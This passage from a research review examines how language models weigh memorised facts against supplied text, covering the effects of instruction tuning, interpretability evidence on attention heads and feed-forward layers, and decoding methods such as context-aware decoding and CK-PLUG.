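Once the model uses the text well, its errors on the Emmy examples become small, and examples like Einstein's have more influence on the weights. The model can make "violin" even more probable by using what it remembers about Einstein, so training shifts some attention from the text back to his name. This does no harm when the text and memory agree, but it makes the model more likely to answer "violin" even when a later prompt states that Einstein played the trumpet.

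The researchers proved that this can happen in a simplified model with one layer. If p_c is the probability of the context answer and p_a that of the memorised answer, they define

M_C = p_c / (p_c + p_a)

M_C is the counterpart of the memorisation ratio, but it uses probabilities and measures reliance on the text instead of memory. In the simplified model, M_C rises in the first training step and falls in the second. The proof assumes a suitable learning rate and at least as many examples that need the text as redundant ones. It shows that the mechanism can produce this rise and fall, but not that it must do so in a full-sized model.

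Two other kinds of learning can make the shift worse. Examples that ask for a fact without supplying any text also teach the model to attend to the name in the question. As the model trains on Emmy's example, it can also memorise which instrument she plays, so it doesn't need the text there either.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

The fall in reliance on the text does not seem to happen simply because the model learns more of the facts used in the tests. Goyal and colleagues removed the examples that mentioned countries or their capitals, about 5% of the total, from Alpaca, another of the instruction datasets. When they tested Llama2-7B on false capitals, its reliance on the text still rose and then fell.

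The decline in reliance on the text remained when the researchers kept only the training examples that included a text, about 30% of Alpaca, which suggests that a shortage of such examples was not the cause. It also occurred when they trained on SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset in which every passage contains the answer word for word. Overfitting was also an unlikely cause, because reliance on the text often peaked well before the model had seen every training example once. Telling the model to answer only from the text did not prevent the decline either.

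The best evidence for their explanation comes from removing redundant examples. They measured how well the model could predict each answer without the accompanying text, then dropped the 25% of examples that it predicted best. When the model was trained on the rest, its reliance on the text barely declined with Alpaca and did not decline with SQuAD. The smaller amount of data is unlikely to be the reason, since reliance had still declined when they removed about 70% of Alpaca.

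### The effect of the chat format

Instruction tuning also teaches a model to recognise a chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* that these markers can make a model worse at using information the user supplies.

Researchers tested eight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters by hiding a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in a long, unrelated text, asking about it, and counting how many of its keywords appeared in the answer. Most models performed worse after instruction tuning, but improved when the researchers removed the chat template. Llama-2-13B-Chat reproduced 92.1% of the keywords with the template and 95.8% without it. The gap was smaller for the 7B version, which reproduced 99.2% with the template and 99.8% without it.

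Tuning had evidently not destroyed the models' ability to find the sentence. With the template, they attended less to the user's words and more to the start of the assistant's reply. Wang and colleagues think the models learned this from examples they could answer without the user's text, which would fit the explanation by Goyal and colleagues.

However, the hidden sentence didn't contradict anything the models had memorised. The test therefore shows that chat formatting can make a model overlook text, but not that it makes the model favour its memory over text that contradicts it.

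### What training with text costs

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, tuned two versions of each of three models, one with relevant passages and one without, on data built from the same 29,000 examples. The table compares their scores when the test prompts included relevant text. It shows the average over 11 datasets, then the score on one of them, a version of Natural Questions with passages that contradict the models' memory.

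| Model | All 11 datasets: tuned without text → with text | Contradicting passages: tuned without text → with text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 → 59.2 | 54.1 → 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 → 61.5 | 60.7 → 72.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 → 66.5 | 58.2 → 71.0 |

Training with text helped most when the text contradicted memory, but it didn't help on every dataset. For example, Llama 3.1's score on ordinary Natural Questions fell from 48.0 to 46.2.

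The versions trained with text also did worse when the test supplied no text, seemingly in part because they learned fewer new facts during tuning. When Lee and colleagues deliberately used false facts, the versions trained without text memorised more of them and forgot more of what they already knew. Training with text therefore limits what a model learns from the examples but protects its older knowledge.

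The improvement also appeared in systems that describe pictures, which the researchers built from the tuned models. Systems based on models trained with text generally invented fewer details. On one test that penalised invented details, the Llama 3.1 system's score rose from 55.7 to 74.2.

These results seem to contradict the decline that Goyal and colleagues found, but the two studies made different comparisons. Lee and colleagues compared two finished models, while Goyal and colleagues followed each model through training. A model trained with supporting text could finish ahead of one trained without it and still be below its own peak. This is a better explanation than Lee and colleagues' suggestion that earlier studies found a loss because their training data didn't include supporting text, since the decline also occurred with SQuAD and with the part of Alpaca that included such text.

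Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, found a similar drawback in pretraining. They trained models with 20 to 750 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of long books, but varied how much preceding text the models could use, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Scores on multiple-choice questions given without accompanying text peaked at around 2,048 tokens and then fell.

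The short test questions may have put models trained on long texts at a disadvantage. But when the researchers kept the training sequences long but removed the connections between distant parts of the text, both the initial gain and the later decline disappeared. This suggests that the useful information in the text caused both changes, not just its length.

Their theoretical argument explains why a model might store less. Let I_k(ρ) be the least information about a task that the weights must hold to keep the error at or below ρ when the model can use k tokens of text. If m is larger than k, then

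I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ)

The result holds because a model with more text can always ignore the extra part and do what it would have done with less. It shows that longer text can reduce how much a model needs to memorise, but not that training will make it memorise less.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this more directly by fine-tuning Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Every training question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were from the same field as the question. Training with more documents from the question's field raised accuracy when the test documents supported the right answer, but lowered it when there were no documents or when they supported a wrong answer. The researchers call this dependence on documents "context addiction", the opposite of over-reliance on memory.

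Text doesn't always have this effect. In experiments with very small models, adding more worked examples to the training prompts made the models depend more on examples for simple operations on bits and strings of characters, but not for a type of arithmetic. The researchers suggest that models come to depend on examples when using them is easier than learning the rule. This also helps explain the results of Goyal and colleagues, since memory can be easier to use than the text when the text only repeats a known fact.

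### Does post-training increase reliance on memory?

Fouilhé and colleagues compared base models with post-trained versions of the same size, putting one false statement before each question. Their results are evidence against any simple answer. The table shows how post-training changed the share of memorised answers, in percentage points.

| Kind of fact | Qwen3 | Ministral-3 Instruct | Ministral-3 Reasoning |
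|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
| Athletes' sports | −11.8 | +7.1 | −3.0 |
| Book authors | −11.4 | +38.0 | +4.5 |
| Company headquarters | +0.1 | +12.1 | −2.4 |
| Company founders | −11.1 | +17.1 | +2.8 |
| Official languages | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |
| Average | −12.7 | +20.9 | −5.0 |

The effect of post-training differs greatly between model sizes, which the averages don't show. On book authors, post-training lowered the share of memorised answers by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 7.2 points in Qwen3-14B. In Ministral-3 Instruct, it lowered the share by 3.4 points at 3 billion parameters and raised it by 61.6 points at 8 billion.

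Some of these changes may have causes other than a shift in preference between memory and text. A post-trained model could give fewer memorised answers because it has forgotten some facts or gives an answer that matches neither source. The test also left out the chat template. Wang and colleagues found that tuned models used the text better without one, so the test may understate how often post-trained models would give memorised answers in a real chat.

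Kim and colleagues found a large shift towards the text when they compared two base models with versions tuned on a Tulu dataset. Pythia-6.9B's share of memorised answers fell from 86.8% to 18.3%, and its share of context answers rose from 5.3% to 77.7%. For OLMo-7B, memorised answers fell from 55.1% to 21.4% and context answers rose from 38.9% to 71.6%. (Fouilhé and colleagues had measured only 34% memorised capitals for the untuned Pythia-6.9B, but they searched the first ten tokens of each reply instead of 64.)

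This doesn't necessarily conflict with the rise and fall that Goyal and colleagues found, because Kim and colleagues compared the models only before and after tuning. In one set of results from Goyal and colleagues, Llama2-7B's reliance on the text rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. Comparing only the start and end would show a small improvement but not the much larger decline after the peak.

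The evidence therefore supports the claim that post-training can shift the balance between memory and text by tens of percentage points, in a direction that depends on the training recipe. It doesn't support a general claim that post-training makes models favour one or the other. The experiments with controlled data suggest that the most important factor is how often the training examples require the model to use the text. Fouilhé and colleagues didn't test whether this explains the difference between Qwen3 and Ministral-3.

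### Training remedies

The oldest remedy, training on passages with substituted answers, works less well as part of general instruction tuning. When Goyal and colleagues added such passages to Alpaca, equal to 10% of its original size, Llama2-7B relied more on altered biographies. However, it did no better on Memo Trap, and its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. Goyal and colleagues attribute this drop to the added passages, which discourage answers that match the model's memory, even though the correct answers in SQuAD usually match it. Adding passages equal to only 1% of TULU avoided a significant loss on SQuAD but brought little benefit.

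Removing redundant examples addresses the cause more directly, but it lowered scores on the standard tests. It is also hard to do with datasets that don't separate the text from the question, because the developer needs to measure how well the model answers without the text.

A developer can also restrict which weights change during tuning. Goyal and colleagues updated only the weights that control where the model directs its attention. The model then answered from the context more often on the invented world events, but not on the altered biographies or Memo Trap, and its scores on the standard tests could fall. When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the models used correct documents better but were misled more by false ones. Training only the feed-forward layers, which researchers associate with stored facts, made the models more accurate without documents and less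 vulnerable to false ones. Restricting which weights change seems to affect how much a model relies on its memory or the text, without making it better at identifying which is more reliable.

Wang and colleagues instead add a special marker to training requests whose answers depend on the user's text. They identify these requests by measuring how much attention another tuned model pays to the user's words. The model learns to use the text more when the marker is present, without having to do so for every request. In tests on three models, this improved performance on tasks that depended on supplied text and left general performance about the same. The drawback is that a person or program has to add the marker whenever the text matters.

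Lee and colleagues tried mixing examples with and without text. An equal mix gave the best balance in a single model. Using two models, and choosing between them based on whether the prompt included text, gave a slightly higher average score (56.7 compared with 55.6). But this system always sends a prompt with text to the model that relies on text more, so it offers no protection when the text is wrong.

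Kim and colleagues suggest matching the amount of error in the training text to the reliability of the documents the model will use. In their small models, brief further training on error-free text increased reliance on the text they were given, while training on text with some errors increased reliance on memory, mainly for facts the model was confident about. They recommend more errors for systems that search the web and fewer for those that use checked legal or medical databases. The method hasn't yet been shown to work on full-sized models, and deliberately adding errors could teach them false facts.

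*SPARK* (2026) aims to adjust reliance on memory case by case. In one example, its method kept the correct memorised answer, "Manchester United", despite a misleading passage. In another, the model's memorised answer wrongly placed the 1974 South African Grand Prix in Western Cape, but the method followed a passage that correctly placed the circuit in Gauteng. These examples show what a remedy should do, but they don't establish how reliably this method does it.

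Post-training often also includes reinforcement learning, in which a developer scores the model's own answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The controlled experiments described here used example answers instead, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning would work better. Its effect would probably depend on which answers score highly. Rewarding only true answers would do little to make the model use the text when it can give the same answers from memory. It could learn to use the text if it were rewarded for agreeing with altered passages, but it might then do worse on ordinary passages, as happened with SQuAD.

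## What happens inside the model when memory wins, and can it be changed?

Researchers study this in open models, either by reading the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer or by changing some of them to see whether the answer changes. Reading them shows only correlation, because a component can be active whenever the model gives a memorised answer without helping to cause it, so causal evidence has to come from changing them. A change that stops the model from giving the memorised answer may also be a remedy.

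### How a fact reaches the answer

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates this list layer by layer. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately and does much of the factual recall. The model adds both results to the existing state:

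new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

The model predicts the next word from the last token's final state. The earlier prompt about the capital of Poland ends in "A:", where the colon is the last token, so information about Poland has to reach that colon before the model can answer. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identifies two attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 that seem to carry the country's name there, though the evidence is correlational. One of the two can also turn some country names into capitals by itself, so the roles of heads and feed-forward layers aren't strictly separate.

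### Heads that favour memory or the text

Because the outputs add up, researchers can calculate how much each head directly raises one answer's score over another's. Yu and colleagues did this for all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B and found one that consistently favoured the memorised capital. When they multiplied its output by −0.7, the model gave the false capital 88% of the time and the real one 4% of the time. (Fouilhé and colleagues measured 39% memorised capitals in the unmodified model.)

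This is causal evidence, but it overstates how much the head normally matters, because a negative multiplier reverses the head's effect instead of removing it. Yu and colleagues found it harder to push the model towards memory, and they warn that the method may not work on other tasks.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, switched off parts of GPT-2 XL to see which ones affected its prediction. Switching off early feed-forward layers or later attention heads changed the prediction a lot, while switching off late feed-forward layers barely changed it. Some of the later heads supplied the memorised capital city to the last token, and others copied the capital given in the text.

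They then removed either memory heads or context heads from eight models, using only capitals the models knew. Removing memory heads raised the average share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%, and removing context heads raised the share of memorised answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. This is also causal evidence, though from older models and very simple prompts.

Another experiment by Jin and colleagues may help explain why models favour passages that agree with their memory. When the prompt contained both a country's real capital and a false one, GPT-2 XL chose the real one 97.6% of the time. The researchers blocked the flow of information between tokens and found that the model mostly copied this answer from the sentence that matched its memory, instead of recalling it from the country's name.

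A model can also give a memorised answer because it suppresses the answer in the text. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) describes two attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 that attend to the false answer in the text and lower its score. Removing both heads cut the share of memorised answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. This evidence is causal, but the model rarely gave memorised answers even with both heads intact.

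Later work has cast doubt on the idea that each head has a fixed role. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) argue in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that a single head can mix memory and context. According to Fouilhé and colleagues' summary of their results, a head that favours memory can switch to favouring the text when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and the effect of changing several heads together isn't the sum of their separate effects. Removing a "memory head" found with one kind of prompt may therefore have a different effect with another.

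*Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) seems to disagree. It reports that separate sets of heads carry knowledge from memory and knowledge from the text between tokens. This evidence is correlational because it comes from a classifier trained to detect information in hidden states. The finding concerns which information a head carries, and that may be more stable than the head's effect on the answer.

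### When the preference becomes readable

To find out when a model settles on an answer, Fouilhé and colleagues converted the hidden state after each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In all the model families they tested, the probabilities of the memorised answer and the answer in the context separated decisively only in the second half of the network. This evidence is correlational, and the model may form its preference before this method can detect it.

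The method also misses directions in the hidden state that have almost no direct effect on word scores. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) found in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* that this "dark space" helps models use the text they are given. They shuffled the dark part of the hidden states between tokens in four layers of Qwen3-8B. On passages with substituted answers, the share of questions on which the model preferred the passage's answer fell from 88% to 22%. Shuffling a different part, chosen to do similar damage to ordinary word prediction, lowered the share only to 81%.

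The dark shuffle barely affected memory. When the models answered questions about cities, sports and celebrities without any accompanying text, their accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. The shuffle had a weaker effect on context answers in Llama-3.1-8B, where the preference for them fell from 83% to 65%.

These results are causal, but they don't show that the model relied on memory once it could no longer use the text, because the memorised answer and an unrelated name became more probable by nearly the same amount. So when a model ignores a passage, the problem may have more to do with how poorly it reads the passage than with how strong its memory is.

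Conflict with a model's memory also affects its hidden states. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) compared these states for statements that agreed with a model's memory and statements that contradicted it. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the difference more than doubled between layer 2 and layer 64, though not steadily. A simple classifier can use this difference to detect conflicts, but that doesn't show that the model itself uses it.

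### Weak copying and strong recall

ReDeEP, a hallucination detector that Sun, Zang and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, links hallucination to weak use of the text combined with strong recall from feed-forward layers. As Kuleshova and colleagues describe this approach, the detector gives each token a score of the form

hallucination score = reliance on memory − use of the text

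ReDeEP measures reliance on memory by how much the feed-forward layers change the words the model is about to predict, and it measures use of the text from the attention heads. Kuleshova and colleagues kept the memory score but measured use of the text by the size of the dark part of the hidden state. On one question-answering test, their version scored 5 to 8 points higher than ReDeEP at ranking hallucinated answers above faithful ones.

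Successful detection shows that strong recall and weak use of the text accompany hallucinations, but not that changing either would prevent them.

### Switching off feed-forward layers

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, tested such a change in Llama-3-8B. They asked the model each question five times without a passage and kept the questions it answered the same way at least three times. They sorted these answers by whether they contradicted an accurate passage. More feed-forward units were active for the contradicting answers, mainly in layers 20 to 29. Switching off the layers most strongly associated with the contradicting answers made those answers less probable, which is causal evidence that the layers help produce them.

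Both groups of answers in the comparison came from memory, but they differed in whether the memorised answer agreed with the passage. The extra activity may therefore be a sign of wrong memories rather than of reliance on memory in general.

ParamMute switches off eight feed-forward layers, then trains the model to use the supplied passage. The table shows how often replies contained the passage's answer or the memorised one, averaged over six sets of questions on which the model's memory was wrong.

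| Version of Llama-3-8B | Passage's answer | Memorised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Eight selected layers off, plus training | 69.5% | 6.2% |
| Training only | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Selected layers off, no training | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Random layers off, plus training | 67.7% | 7.2% |

The full method raised context answers by 6.2 points, but training alone raised them just as much. Also switching off the selected layers lowered memorised answers by only another 0.8 points. Combining training with switching off attention heads in the same layers gave 68.4% context answers and 6.8% memorised answers. The results therefore only weakly support the claim that feed-forward layers are the main cause. This makes the conflict with Jin and colleagues, who found that late feed-forward layers hardly mattered, less serious than it first appears.

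The gain was much larger on ConFiQA, a test whose passages contain deliberate falsehoods. The share of answers that followed the passage rose from 15.2% (22.5% in another table in the paper) to 69.8%. But training partly on edited passages, without switching anything off, reached 71.0%. ParamMute's advantage was again a slightly lower rate of memorised answers (8.6% compared with 9.7%).

The main drawback is that the model becomes worse at recalling what it memorised. Huang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns the correct answer a lower probability. When the model was given no text, its perplexity rose from 28 to 262 when they switched off the layers, and became too large to measure after the training. The finished model is therefore of little use for questions asked without a document.

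Switching off the layers without further training also seems to make the model worse at reading. Even with the passage present, perplexity rose from 7 to 47, which is hard to reconcile with the 68.6% in the table. The number of layers matters too. The model used the text much less effectively once Huang and colleagues switched off ten.

### Subtracting the memory

Another approach leaves the model's components alone and changes how it chooses each word. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, call theirs context-aware decoding. The model scores every possible next token twice, once with the text in the prompt and once without it. The corrected score is

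(1 + a) × score with the text − a × score without the text

where a sets the strength of the correction. Subtracting the second score penalises words that the model would favour from memory anyway. In this example with a = 1, the answer changes:

| | With the text | Without the text | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2 × 2.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 |
| Context answer | 1.5 | 0 | 2 × 1.5 − 0 = 3.0 |

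Before the correction, the memorised answer has the higher score even though the text is in the prompt. If these were the only two possible words, its probability would be 62%. After the correction, the context answer has a probability of 88%. With these scores, any value of a above 0.2 changes the answer.

Shi and colleagues gave LLaMA a text stating that Argentina had won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many times Argentina had won, the model answered "Two". On passages with substituted answers, their method raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 9.6% to 37.7%. It also raised accuracy on the original passages, from 23.8% to 34.0%, so part of the benefit came from better use of passages in general.

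Context-aware decoding can also remove details that the text doesn't support. When a model summarised an article about the death of the Irish actor Lally, it added that he was 82, which the article excerpt doesn't mention. With context-aware decoding, the summary left out the age.

The gains were smaller for models that already answered well from the passage. For the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 77.1% on the edited passages but fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the original ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's earlier training on these questions.

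Later tests suggest that such losses are more general. Lee, Park and Lim tested context-aware decoding on six newer models and found that it raised scores by 7.8 points on passages with false answers but lowered them by 2.1 points on ordinary passages, where it made 7.1% of the correct answers wrong. Doubling the strength of the correction increased the loss on ordinary passages to 7.7 points.

For example, suppose the right answer scores 3.0 both with and without the text, while another name scores 1.5 with the text and −2.0 without it. The right answer scores higher either way, but with a = 1 its corrected score is 3.0 and the other name's is 5.0. The correction favours the words whose scores the text raised most, even if the text doesn't support them as the answer.

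*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) reports a case where context-aware decoding turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The question was who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and the text correctly named Michael Gambon. The model answered "Michael Gambon" both with and without the text, but with context-aware decoding it answered "Richard Harris", the first actor. The text did not name Harris, but it mentioned the first actor's death, which probably made his name more likely.

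Results also vary between studies. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, context-aware decoding made Llama-3.1-8B worse on all five tests, including three with false passages. Lee, Park and Lim found a benefit, possibly because the studies used different prompts or correction strengths.

The method also requires the model to process two prompts for every answer. A developer needs access to the scores of individual tokens, which Tao and Agrawal could not get for GPT-5.2.

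### Correcting only where there is a conflict

If the correction does harm when memory and text agree, an obvious improvement is to apply it only when they conflict. CK-PLUG, the method in *Parameters vs. Context* (2025), checks this for each token. It compares how uncertain the model is about the next token with and without the text. If the text makes the model more uncertain, the method treats this as a sign of conflict and replaces the usual score with

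α × m + (1 − α) × (c − m)

Here m is the logarithm of the token's probability without the text, c is the logarithm of its probability with the text, and α is a setting from 0 to 1. At α = 1 only memory counts, and at α = 0 only the change caused by the text counts. At α = 0.5 the two m terms cancel, so the tokens keep their normal order.

Changing this setting moved Llama-3-8B's memorisation ratio on passages with false answers from 9.9% to 71.9%, compared with 43.5% without the method. Checking for conflict was essential. With the check, at α = 0, 82.4% of replies contained either the memorised or the context answer, almost as many as normal (83.7%). The share fell to 53.8% when the researchers skipped the check and applied the formula to every token.

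One of the paper's own examples suggests that the method does not always keep the output fluent, as the paper claims it does. When a passage was edited to give Montreal as the Habsburg capital, Llama-3-8B at α = 0 followed the passage, but in a garbled sentence containing "Dynastyczal" and "Pragma" (for Prague).

CK-PLUG can also choose α automatically, giving memory more weight when the text leaves the model less certain. This improved most results on six tasks with ordinary Wikipedia passages, usually by only one or two points. Some scores fell slightly. These tests did not include planted falsehoods, so they don't show whether the automatic setting protects against them.

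Tao and Agrawal's method chooses between memory and text at each token. It uses the prediction made without the text if that prediction is confident and similar to the one made with the text. Otherwise, it uses the prediction made with the text if that one is reasonably confident. In the remaining cases, which made up 1% to 2% of tokens, it applies a correction like context-aware decoding. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing the right source rather than blending the two.

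Adding this choice to context-aware decoding raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy by 27.6 points on questions selected to have a clear right response. That figure is probably inflated, because Tao and Agrawal had tuned the method for this model on the same kind of questions.

Lee, Park and Lim avoid most of the harm without detecting conflicts at all. Their method compares the full prompt with two altered versions. One reverses the instruction, telling the model to use its own knowledge and ignore the passage. The other keeps the instruction but swaps in a passage from another question. The new score is

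s + 1.0 × (s − s_instruction) + 0.5 × (s − s_passage)

where s is the score with the full prompt and the other two are the scores with the altered instruction and the altered passage. The researchers gave the instruction more weight because reversing it has little effect when passage and memory agree, since both lead to the same answer. Strengthening it therefore mainly changes answers where they conflict. The table gives average scores for the six models, including a version of context-aware decoding that adjusts its strength to how much the two predictions differ.

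| Method | Passages with false answers | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| Context-aware decoding, adjusted strength | 63.4 | 74.8 |
| Two altered prompts | 67.4 | 75.5 |

The new method keeps most of the gain without the loss on ordinary passages, although it still turns 3.7% of the correct answers on those passages into wrong ones. It also requires the model to process three prompts instead of one.

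### More belief in false text

In these tests, a higher score on false passages means the model repeated the falsehood more often. On FaithEval, context-aware decoding raised the score from 63.6 to 73.7, and the method with two altered prompts raised it to 70.0. These gains, like ParamMute's large gain on ConFiQA, are improvements only if the task is to report what the passage contains.

A fixed CK-PLUG setting suits a system whose documents are either consistently more reliable or consistently less reliable than the model's memory. It doesn't help a system that receives both good and bad documents.

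Tao and Agrawal's method is meant to handle that mixture, but it did little against the hardest misleading passages. On 100 questions with such passages, Llama-3.1-8B answered 50% correctly without the passages, 29% with them, and 31% with both the passages and the method. The method protects a memorised answer only when the passage barely changes the model's prediction. A persuasive false passage changes the prediction a lot, as a genuine correction does, so the method follows both.
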